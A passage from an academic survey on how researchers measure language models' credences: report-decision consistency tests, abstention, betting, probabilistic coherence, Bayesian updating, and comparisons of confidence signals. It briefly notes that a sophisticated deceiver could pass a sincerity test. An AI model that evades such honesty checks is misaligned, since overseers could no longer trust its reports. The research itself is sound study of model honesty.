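Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, give two conditions for testing a model's reported probabilities without knowing its goals. First, once the report is known, the model's choice should not help predict the outcome. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, but the patients it would diagnose as ill turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Its decisions then use information that its reports leave out. Second, as the reported probability of illness rises, the choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the model's behavior is indistinguishable from that of a roughly rational agent that has some set of goals and whose credences are the reported ones.

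Researchers tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical case, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model setting and case type failed the first condition. Adding the model's decision to its reported probability reduced the squared error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with more reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the second condition, choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly violated the condition in one.

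A model can fail the first condition without hiding anything. If its report is its credence plus a random error, a decision based on the credence will carry information that the report lacks. Passing both conditions does not prove sincerity either, since a sophisticated deceiver could pass, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge.

Smolin and Wilder, whose approach allows for such random error, collected 16 responses to each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some responses and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. A single reported probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other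 responses combined.

Some prompts posed the same decision in different terms. In one, the model was to act if the probability was above 33%; in another, a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm; and in a third, the model could take a bet that won two points or lost one. The strongest models treated the three almost alike. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability, which could be a framing effect or risk aversion.

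Some of this predictability could come from the cases rather than from anything particular to the model. Any competent reader would give an obviously ill patient a high probability of disease and recommend a test. Smolin and Wilder therefore had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked further questions after each chain of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reported probabilities for a case came from differences between the chains. Reports and decisions also generally predicted each other better when they followed the same chain. Differences between cases can't explain that, but the text of the reasoning alone might, since both responses could draw on it.

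### Choosing whether to answer

In ordinary use, chatbots face the choice of whether to answer a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option trivia questions and measured its confidence from its output probabilities after temperature scaling. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer, and told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions the first time.

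GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it later declined much better than the questions' general difficulty, their subject matter or the ease of retrieving relevant information did. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. That threshold would suit a player who loses about 3.3 points for each wrong answer and gains one for each right answer, but nobody had set such a penalty. The figure also depends on rescaling the model's probabilities with a temperature of 4.1. In a two-way choice, a rescaled probability of 0.77 would originally have been 0.993. The experiment shows that GPT-4o tends to decline when its probabilities are less decisive, but not what credence it requires before it answers.

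To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. It declined 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. But they built the steering pattern by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer over declining with questions where that preference was weak. The pattern may therefore represent willingness to answer as well as confidence in the answer.

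Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model acts on its confidence. This division is inconclusive because their measure of confidence includes the probability of the option to decline. Gemma always output its most probable option, so a shift in probability from declining to answering is nearly the same as the behavior the analysis was supposed to explain.

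In a final experiment, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated level, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Both the stated level and the model's earlier confidence affected how often the model declined to answer. Gemma's behavior depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Given the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the stated level reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one.

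### Reported confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined which measure of confidence best predicts such choices. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing that a decision would follow. Kumaran then showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

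Reported confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Calibrated log-probabilities predicted the two about equally well, with an average difference of only 0.015 in the four models that did not reason before answering. In those models, log-probabilities also predicted correctness better than reported confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. Kumaran then removed the part of reported confidence that the log-probabilities explained. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

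The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar pattern. A probe reading them just after the model's answer, before any mention of a choice, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only about 0.66. Kumaran concludes that reported confidence reflects a readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of whether the answer is right.

The reports predict the models' choices better than they predict correctness, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to catch errors, but less of one for anyone who wants to measure credence. People act on what they believe, whether or not it is true, so a good measure of an overconfident person's credence would also predict their choices better than their correctness. The reports of these models have some connection to behavior, which Damani and colleagues' training had left open.

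Something other than a credence might still connect the rating and the decision. Both are judgments about an answer shown in the prompt, whereas the log-probabilities come from choosing the answer. A general tendency to stand by certain kinds of answer would affect both judgments and make them agree. Varying the penalty for a wrong answer would help separate the two explanations, because readiness to commit should fall as the penalty rises, while a credence should stay the same.

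### Bets

Bets can reveal more about a model's confidence than a choice between answering and declining, because the model also chooses how much to risk. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet an invented currency on their predictions. Predictions backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, while those with tiny stakes were much less reliable.

To infer a model's credence from its stake, researchers need to know its attitude to risk. At even odds, an agent that wanted the highest average winnings would stake everything on any claim it thought more likely than not. An agent that wanted its wealth to grow as fast as possible over many bets would stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of it, where *p* is its credence, so at a credence of 0.7 it would stake 40%. The stakes in the pilot are evidently related to confidence, but two models with different credences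 could place the same stake.

Asking for odds without an actual bet works less well. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models what odds they would offer on their answers to questions about causation. GPT-4-turbo had reported at least 95% confidence in 78% of its answers, yet it never offered odds better than even, while Mistral Large 2 nearly always did. The researchers think the models interpreted the word "odds" differently, in which case the odds are a poor measure of how confident the models were.

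### Why credences should be coherent

Bets also provide an argument that credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and a credence of 0.6 that he didn't. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he did, and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if he didn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1, whoever directed the film. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of credences is open to a Dutch book if and only if it is incoherent, meaning that it violates the rules of probability (Andrews and Sarkar, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, 2026).

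A second argument applies even to an agent with no interest in money, provided it aims at accuracy. If Fincher did direct the film, the total Brier penalty for the two credences is

$$(1 - 0.6)^2 + (0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$$

If he didn't, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so they are more accurate whatever the truth is. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes a general theorem, due to Predd and colleagues, that for any proper scoring rule and any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever the truth is. With the Brier penalty, the improvement is at least the squared distance to the nearest coherent set, which here is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

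The theorem does not imply that coherent credences are accurate. Credences of 0.1 that Fincher directed the film and 0.9 that he didn't are coherent, but their penalty is 1.62, much higher than 0.52.

### How coherent are models' probabilities?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of related events and combined them in expressions that equal zero for any coherent set. One such expression is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). The models' judgments broke the rules in some of the same systematic ways as people's. Zhu and Griffiths relate this to the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. On this theory, the mind estimates a probability by imagining a few cases, and then moves the result towards one half to allow for the small sample. If the event occurs in *k* of *N* imagined cases, the estimate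 is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

where *β* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose *N* is 10 and *β* is 1, and that four of the imagined days are rainy, two of them warm and two cold. The estimate for rain is 5/12, or 0.42. The estimates for warm rain and cold rain are 3/12 each, which makes 0.50. The judgments are incoherent even though the imagined days behind them are perfectly consistent.

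In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured inconsistencies in models' forecasts by the profit a trader could make from them. They also devised ArbitrageForecaster, a procedure that adjusts a model's forecasts to remove opportunities for such profit. Unlike temperature scaling, it doesn't require the correct answers, but it may not recover the model's credence. If a model gave 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, the procedure would change both figures to 0.5, even if the model's credence in the claim was 0.6 and only the figure for the negation was wrong.

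In a newer test, Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, using a separate conversation for each of 14 related questions. They calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. The average ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For a single claim and its negation, those profits would correspond to giving both a credence of about 0.502 or 0.70, respectively. The models' accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase gpt-oss-120b's incoherence tenfold.

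Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. Suppose a news source reports a claim, and a model thinks there is a 70% chance that the source is careful. If it gives the claim a probability of 0.9 on the assumption that the source is careful and 0.5 on the assumption that it is careless, its overall probability should be

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$$

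Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9.

Potash asked some questions in three wordings, so that random variation could be separated from incoherence that persists across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large errors overall. GLM's errors were mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would remove much of the error. Some of Gemini's errors persisted in every wording. In all seven models, answers were less accurate where inconsistencies were larger.

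High coherence on these questions is not always evidence of a stable credence. Many prompts stated every number needed to calculate the answer, so a model that calculates correctly each time will be coherent without having any prior view. Questions that described the evidence only in words such as "usually" are a better test, because the model had to choose its own numbers. Some models did much worse on the most complex of these.

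*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation but often incoherent across separate ones. The coherence within a conversation calls for similar caution, because a model that has already given a claim 70% can give its negation 30% by subtraction.

### Irrational credences or none at all?

Pawitan and Holmes conclude from overconfidence and sensitivity to prompts that current models lack "any internally coherent sense of confidence". Smolin and Wilder point out that people's probability judgments are also incoherent, yet few would conclude that people have no credences. Their test doesn't require a model's stated probabilities to obey the rules of probability. Yamin and colleagues likewise hold that an agent can sincerely have incoherent credences. In their medical tests, the models whose reports best matched their decisions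 were not necessarily the most coherent.

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational from arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them. Something is arational if no such standard applies to it, as with a toaster. Hofweber and colleagues think base models generally have no beliefs, which would make them arational too.

That matters because the training text contradicts itself. Suppose 60% of the answers to "Did Fincher direct it?" in the text are yes, and so are 60% of the answers to "Did someone else direct it?", because different people discuss the two questions. A base model that learned both frequencies would give a probability of 0.6 to each yes. This wouldn't be a mistake, and the accuracy argument wouldn't count against it, because pretraining scores the model's probabilities against the text, not the truth.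 If the model is then fine-tuned for truthfulness, the same two probabilities become a mistake.

Researchers cannot work out which credences ordinary training text supports. In 2024, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues addressed this problem with partly artificial data based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe given these data, and therefore how a model's probabilities should change after one of its facts was edited. The model's revisions fell short of this ideal, and contradictions in the data do not justify the shortfall because the calculation takes them into account.

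Incoherence alone therefore doesn't refute a credence attribution, but its size and pattern matter. Under the Bayesian Sampler, consistent information can produce inconsistent reports, and random variation between wordings could do the same. The attribution is harder to defend if a model's figure for a claim hardly constrains its figures for the negation and for closely related claims. Hess and Levine similarly suggest that if several probes give nearly coherent figures for a set of claims, one might say that the model has beliefs about them. If the figures conflict badly, either the model has no such beliefs or the probes have missed them.

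### Revising credences in the light of evidence

Coherence also requires credences to change in line with Bayes' theorem. If evidence is four times as likely on one hypothesis as on its rival, the odds on the first should quadruple, which would raise a credence of 0.50 to 0.80. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared this ideal with the output probabilities of base models from five families. In one example, the text describes someone who prefers reading "social observers", and the model predicts whether the person's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare.

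The probabilities usually moved in the right direction, and larger models came closer to the ideal, but every model's probabilities moved too little. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shifts in log-odds were on average 0.46 times as large as they should have been, so the evidence above would raise 0.50 only to about 0.65. The result is clearer evidence about how models predict text than about what they believe. "My favourite author is Jane Austen" concerns an imaginary speaker, and Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether such token probabilities reflect the beliefs a model would act on.

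A Bayesian reasoner also can't expect its credence to drift in a particular direction. If its credence in a claim is 0.6 and it has an even chance of seeing evidence that would raise this to 0.8, not seeing that evidence must lower the credence to 0.4, so that the average stays 0.6. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models violated it on simple artificial data.

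*From Evidence to Belief* tested how reported confidence responds to different kinds of evidence. The table shows the average confidence and accuracy of two models on science questions.

| Text supplied with the question | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supporting evidence | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
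| Conflicting evidence | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Supporting and conflicting evidence | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Evidence for another question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Supporting evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant text, which should have had no effect, lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by almost 14 points, far more than conflicting evidence did. Adding conflicting statements to the supporting evidence made almost no difference.

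These figures are hard to read as changes in credence, because each is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave at the time. Suppose a model is 85% confident that animal cells get energy from food using mitochondria, then reads a false passage about chloroplasts and answers "chloroplasts" with 83% confidence. The reported figure fell by two points, but the model's credence in mitochondria fell from 85% to at most 17%. To measure revision, a researcher has to ask about the same proposition before and after the new evidence.

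### Standing by an answer

Pawitan and Holmes also measured confidence by persistence, or whether a model keeps its answer when asked to think again. On a set of logic questions, the original GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers and GPT-4o changed 18%. GPT-4-turbo also changed its answers often, although it had reported 100% confidence in every one. GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 abandoned so many correct answers that their second attempts were less accurate overall than their first.

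A change of answer doesn't always reveal a low credence. "Please think again carefully" offers no argument, but people tend to say it when they have noticed a mistake, so a model could reasonably treat it as weak evidence of one. Or the model might have learned to change its answer when asked to reconsider. How often the models changed their answers also depended on how the researchers phrased the request. Making the same request about answers the model has good reason to trust, such as simple sums, would help to show how much of the change is compliance.

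Hofweber and colleagues' remark that stronger beliefs are harder to give up needs a qualification, because a credence's resistance to new evidence also depends on how much evidence it is already based on. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 10,000 tosses has a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will be heads, and ten heads in a row would hardly change it. Someone who knows only that a coin is biased, but not which way, also starts at 0.5, but the same ten heads would make them nearly certain of an eleventh.

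## What happens when the techniques are compared on the same questions

If several techniques measure a model's credence in a proposition, they should give similar results on the same questions. Small changes in procedure, such as asking for a word instead of a percentage, should make little difference. Mercury and electronic thermometers work on different principles, so when they agree on the temperature of a bath, there is good reason to think that both measure something real.

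Two techniques can agree on the confidence numbers themselves or only on the order in which they rank the questions, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers give different readings but rank temperatures the same way. Agreement on order matters more, because a researcher can convert one scale to another but cannot repair a wrong order. Researchers usually measure it with rank correlation, which is 1 if two techniques put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Two techniques can also predict accuracy equally well while disagreeing about which answers are likely to be wrong. For example, if a model makes 20 mistakes and each technique gives low confidence to a different ten, the two may get the same score.

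### An audit of three techniques

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared reported confidence, answer agreement and activation probes, having fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. They tested four assistants and one base model from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Three question sets covered factual recall (popular subjects, obscure subjects and deliberately difficult questions), and three covered mathematics (school word problems and two levels of competition problems). Each model got 500 questions from each set, for 30 combinations of model and question set.

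The researchers measured agreement by sampling ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.8. The probe's input was the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer. They trained the probe to predict whether the ten answers would vary more than the median for that combination, rather than whether the model would be right. Like P(IK), the probe's output applies to the question rather than to any particular answer.

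Ghosh and colleagues asked for reported confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the choice format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass earned nothing. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice.

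Some of this failure arises because the numbers vary so little (13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher), which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. The correlation is also limited because a model can only answer or pass, while its numbers are graded. Even if a model passed on exactly the quarter of questions where its numbers were lowest, the correlation would be 0.75. These limits would weaken a positive correlation, but they would not make it slightly negative. The models also passed 26.8% of the time when they gave a number of 90 or more, although the scoring rule favors answering at any confidence above two-thirds. Either the numbers do not express the confidence behind the choices, or the models did not follow the scoring rule, which is a real possibility with models this small.

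Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals for 842 test questions, treating the labels as reported confidence. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Reported confidence had the lowest calibration error, but agreement had the best Brier score and twice the resolution of reported confidence, meaning that it separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The reports did well on calibration because they stayed close to the overall success rate. In nine of the ten combinations that supplied these questions, they never rose above 0.5. Their calibration lead over the probe nearly disappears with 10 bins instead of 15, because the probe's error falls to 0.034, compared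 with 0.033 for the reports.

A model that outputs "90" nearly every time and is right 28% of the time is not well calibrated. The low error was measured on figures that Ghosh and colleagues had rescaled separately for each combination. Rescaling also made the model's reports and the probe appear to agree, raising their pooled correlation from 0.086 to 0.83. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between combinations. If a model gets 80% of one set right and 20% of another, any two rescaled signals will tend to be high on the first set and low on the second, even if they are unrelated within each set.

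Agreement correlated moderately with the probe's output in most combinations. But the probe's training target came from the same ten answers used to measure agreement, so the correlation is weak evidence that the two methods independently measured the same quantity.

The probe was also compared with a classifier that used only the words of the question, giving more weight to rare words. In nine of the 11 usable factual-recall combinations, this classifier did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became informative. This may be because some kinds of factual question get less consistent answers and can be identified by their wording. The probe did better at deeper layers, and at its best layer it beat the word classifier in all 11 combinations, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.81, though picking the best of 21 layers favors the probe. On school word problems,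 the word classifier did poorly (0.50 to 0.63), and the probe did better even at its first informative layer (0.66 to 0.72).

Ghosh and colleagues had also expected the gaps between reports and the other signals to depend on features of the question, such as its length or whether it included a date, but no feature predicted the gaps within any single combination. They had planned to test another hypothesis by comparing the base model with its assistant version, but abandoned the test because the base model used only two of the five labels.

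### Larger and newer models

Qwen2.5 models of this size are small and old by current standards. Outside researchers cannot repeat the whole audit on the leading closed models because they have no access to the activations and often none to the output probabilities, so only partial comparisons exist for those models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never supplied output probabilities and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

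Hsiao compared two methods against experts' ratings of written summaries, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as judges. For the first, Hsiao had the model rate a summary on a scale and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. For the second, Hsiao warned the model that it had been overconfident, had it argue both sides, and asked for a verdict of true or false with a confidence from 0 to 100. In the GPT-5 models, reported confidence performed better on the more subjective criteria, contrary to the usual advice to prefer token probabilities. But only the second method included the warning and the debate, so its advantage may not come from reported confidence itself. These steps matter in newer models too. On a test of factual faithfulness, they cut the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reported confidence from 8.9% to 3.8%.

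Kumaran used matched answers from models that included GPT-4o and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and again the format affected the confidence reported. When asked for a number in one test, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of exactly 100 on over 98% of questions, but its choices among ten labelled ratings varied enough to analyse. Labelled ratings best predicted the Gemma models' later decisions, while numbers were better predictors for GPT-4o and Qwen3.

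No technique did best on every measure in a test of GPT-4.1-mini. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares answer agreement, the average of ten confidence reports and P(True) on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the reports and 0.19 for P(True). But accepting answers in order of reported confidence, highest first, would have given a lower average error rate than accepting them in order of agreement, 0.30 compared with 0.44. With only 50 questions, all of these differences could be due to chance.

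### One answer, several token probabilities

The result of a comparison can also depend on how researchers read a single signal. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) isolated this effect. They had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four collections and, in the same reply, state their confidence. They kept each answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they computed the average probability of its tokens.

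| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| The question, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| The original prompt, asking for a guess and a probability | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 throughout, so it looks much better than token probability measured after a bare question and somewhat worse than token probability measured after the original prompt. The gap in calibration error between the two signals changed by an average of 0.287 from one context to the other, nearly the size of the gap itself (0.304). The better signal clearly changed in eight of the 20 combinations of model and collection, both for calibration error and for AUROC. In all 20, token probability ranked the answers better in the original prompt, so the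 context changed the order of the answers and not just the scale of the probabilities. The shift was at least as large in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

Surface form competition probably explains much of this. After a bare question, a model might begin "The film was directed by", which leaves little probability for a reply that begins "David Fincher" even if the model is certain of the fact. An instruction to give a short guess removes most of the competition, and it produced most of the improvement. A fixed set of options also removes the competition, and it made the shift small in four of the five models. The original prompt also has an advantage because the model chose its answer under that prompt.

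The models' stated confidence also had problems. Kim and Kang put answers of their choosing into the reply and let the model state only the probability. On trivia questions, the standard form of a correct answer got 11 points more confidence than another accepted form. The two should get the same figure, unless the model does not know that they mean the same thing. Across all four collections of questions, a correct answer got only six points more than a plausible wrong one.

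### Why earlier papers disagreed

Some apparent contradictions arise because papers use the same name for different measures. Tian and colleagues found that a model's reports of its confidence were better calibrated than its "conditional probabilities", but they used that term for frequencies among ten sampled answers, because the token probabilities were hidden. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among answers worked better than reports. A 2024 paper by Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities worked better than reports on less common questions. It measured those probabilities with a prompt that also asked how certain the model was, and Kim and Kang found that token probabilities rank answers well in that kind of context.

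Kim and Kang reviewed 12 such studies, which used 15 methods to measure the signal they compared with reports. Nine methods took the signal from a prompt that did not ask for confidence and six from one that did, though the reviewers had to infer the context from the description for four of the 15. The studies also used different models, questions and scores. Calibration error also depends on how often the model is right. Token probabilities were usually below the model's accuracy after a bare question and always above it in the original prompt, so harder questions favored the bare question and easier ones favored the original prompt.

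Even the rule for marking answers can affect measured calibration. When Kim and Kang accepted only exact matches with a listed answer, the calibration gap after a bare question changed by 0.181, though the models' answers and confidence stayed the same.

### Four signals in seven languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that question format can also reverse a ranking of techniques. They tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They compared four measures of confidence: the probability of the option letter, agreement among ten answers, a percentage reported by the model, and a phrase such as "possibly". To convert phrases to numbers, they asked native speakers of each language for the lowest and highest chance that a phrase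 suggested, fitted a probability distribution to those ranges, and matched new phrases to similar ones.

The letter probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement, phrases and percentages. The letter probabilities did so well partly because their prompt asked only for a letter. Their average calibration error was 0.11 with that prompt, and 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a phrase of confidence and gave examples. Some of the verbal figures were below 25% for the option the model chose from four. Those figures cannot be coherent credences in the model's best answer, because the most probable of four exclusive options must have a probability of at least 25%.

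The order changed when the models were not given answer options. On 500 questions per language, five assistants had an average calibration error of 0.490 with phrases and 0.537 with the average probability of the answer's tokens. Both signals performed poorly. The models were right about a quarter of the time, so a constant confidence of 25% would have been far better calibrated, and the AUROCs were only 0.56 and 0.55. The models also produced separate answers for each signal, so this part of the study, unlike Kim and Kang's, does not compare the signals on the same answers.

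Calibration error was lower in English than in every other language, though the difference from French could be due to chance. Differences in accuracy did not explain the whole gap. Terranova and colleagues compared averages over questions, not a model's figures for the same question in two languages, so their results do not show that a model's credence in a proposition changes with the language. In their survey, Italian and Hindi speakers took expressions of low certainty to convey more confidence than most others did, and Japanese speakers took expressions of high certainty to convey less. A researcher who used an English scale to convert phrases from all seven languages into numbers might therefore find differences between models' credences that come only from the conversion.

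### Stable figures that ignore the answer

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found that most confidence figures changed little when the instruction was reworded, although the results so far suggest that such figures are fragile. They tested ten techniques on 11 models, using ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". On a set of science questions, the standard deviation across wordings averaged about 0.01 for reported confidence and 0.05 for P(True).

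The findings are compatible because the two teams changed and measured different things. Xia and colleagues changed the wording of an instruction and measured the standard deviation of the model's reports, while Ghosh and colleagues changed the kind of response and measured changes in the order of the reports. If a model always reports between 94% and 96%, its standard deviation is tiny, but a change of format can still completely reorder its reports.

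A stable confidence measure is useful only if it still changes when it should. Xia and colleagues therefore sampled different answers to the same question and measured how much more the confidence varied between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On the science questions, this difference averaged 0.03 for reports, 0.18 for P(True) and 0.21 for Azaria and Mitchell's probe. It was 0.00 for P(IK), which is computed from the question alone.

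A simulation shows that the usual scores reveal little about whether confidence depends on the answer. An estimator given the difficulty of each question, but not the answer, had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It would still give "Fincher" and "Tarantino" the same confidence, as the surrogate figures for GPT-4 did. Xia and colleagues left out answer agreement because their test itself needs repeated answers.

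### What disagreement could mean

Researchers should check that the techniques concern the same proposition before drawing conclusions about a model from a disagreement between them. A probe on the question, the share of sampled answers that match the most common one, and a rating of one particular answer can differ without conflict, just as a student can expect to do well in an exam and still doubt their answer to question three.

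If the proposition is the same, the instruments may simply be bad. Random error lowers the correlation between two measures even if both reflect one quantity. With independent errors,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

where *R* is a measure's reliability, the correlation between repeated uses of it. Two measures of a single credence, each with a reliability of 0.25, would correlate at only 0.25. Averaging over repetitions and wordings should then bring them together, unless the reports are stuck near 100%.

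Another possibility is that the techniques measure several real internal quantities. Results from Kumaran and colleagues favor this reading for the models they studied. The part of reported confidence that token probabilities do not explain still predicted whether the model would keep its answer. If the reports were only a noisier version of the token probabilities, that part should have predicted nothing. The part of the token probabilities that the reports do not explain predicted the same decision, and also whether answers were right (average AUROC 0.69). Kumaran and colleagues also traced Gemma's reports to activations that token probabilities do not explain, which supports the same reading.

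A model may also have no single credence in a proposition, with each prompt producing its own state of confidence. The large effect of context in Kim and Kang's study fits this explanation, but it fits surface form competition at least as well. To support the claim that there is no single credence, researchers would need techniques that give repeatable results and respond to the content of the answer, but still disagree about the same proposition. The audit by Ghosh and colleagues does not meet that standard because its reports were not repeatable across formats. It is a philosophical question whether disagreement between better techniques would count against the existence of credences.

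### Reporting a measurement

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for comparing reports with token probabilities. The table extends it to the other techniques.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The proposition or answer, in its exact words | Two correct forms of an answer differed by 11 points in Kim and Kang's trivia test |
| The full prompt, including the chat format | The same answers had an average token probability of 0.15 or 0.73 |
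| The format and scale of a report | Three formats correlated at 0.25 or less in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues |
| Temperature, truncation and number of samples | The settings change how often each answer appears, and small samples add random error |
| How one combines tokens or groups answers | A different grouping changes each answer's share |
| Any rescaling, and the data behind it | Rescaling raised a correlation from 0.086 to 0.83 |
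| A probe's layer, training labels and a words-only baseline | Word counts matched the early probe in nine of 11 factual-recall combinations |
| The rule for marking answers right or wrong | Requiring exact matches moved a calibration gap by 0.181 |
| A ranking score beside a calibration score, with the bins | The best-calibrated signal in the audit had the lowest resolution |

Even changing the scale from the usual 0–100 to 0–20 improved confidence reports, according to *Rescaling confidence* (2026). Researchers should say how many replies they could not use. On a set of competition mathematics problems, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found a readable confidence report for only three of 50 questions, so an average over those three would be weak evidence about the other 47.

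Results need a margin of error, preferably from repeated runs. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.069 ± 0.009 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of 0.086 ± 0.019. These ranges overlap, so a single run could have put the two models in the opposite order.

A researcher could report that a model, asked "Who directed *Fight Club*?" 100 times in fresh conversations at temperature 1 with no truncation, named Fincher 40 times. Others can then repeat the measurement, try a different wording, and decide for themselves whether to call the result a credence. Writing only that "the model is 40% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" omits nearly everything in the table.

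## Whether language models have credences to measure

If a model names Fincher in 40 of 100 trials, we know how often it gave that answer. Whether this frequency also measures the model's credence depends on what a credence is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

### Three views of credence

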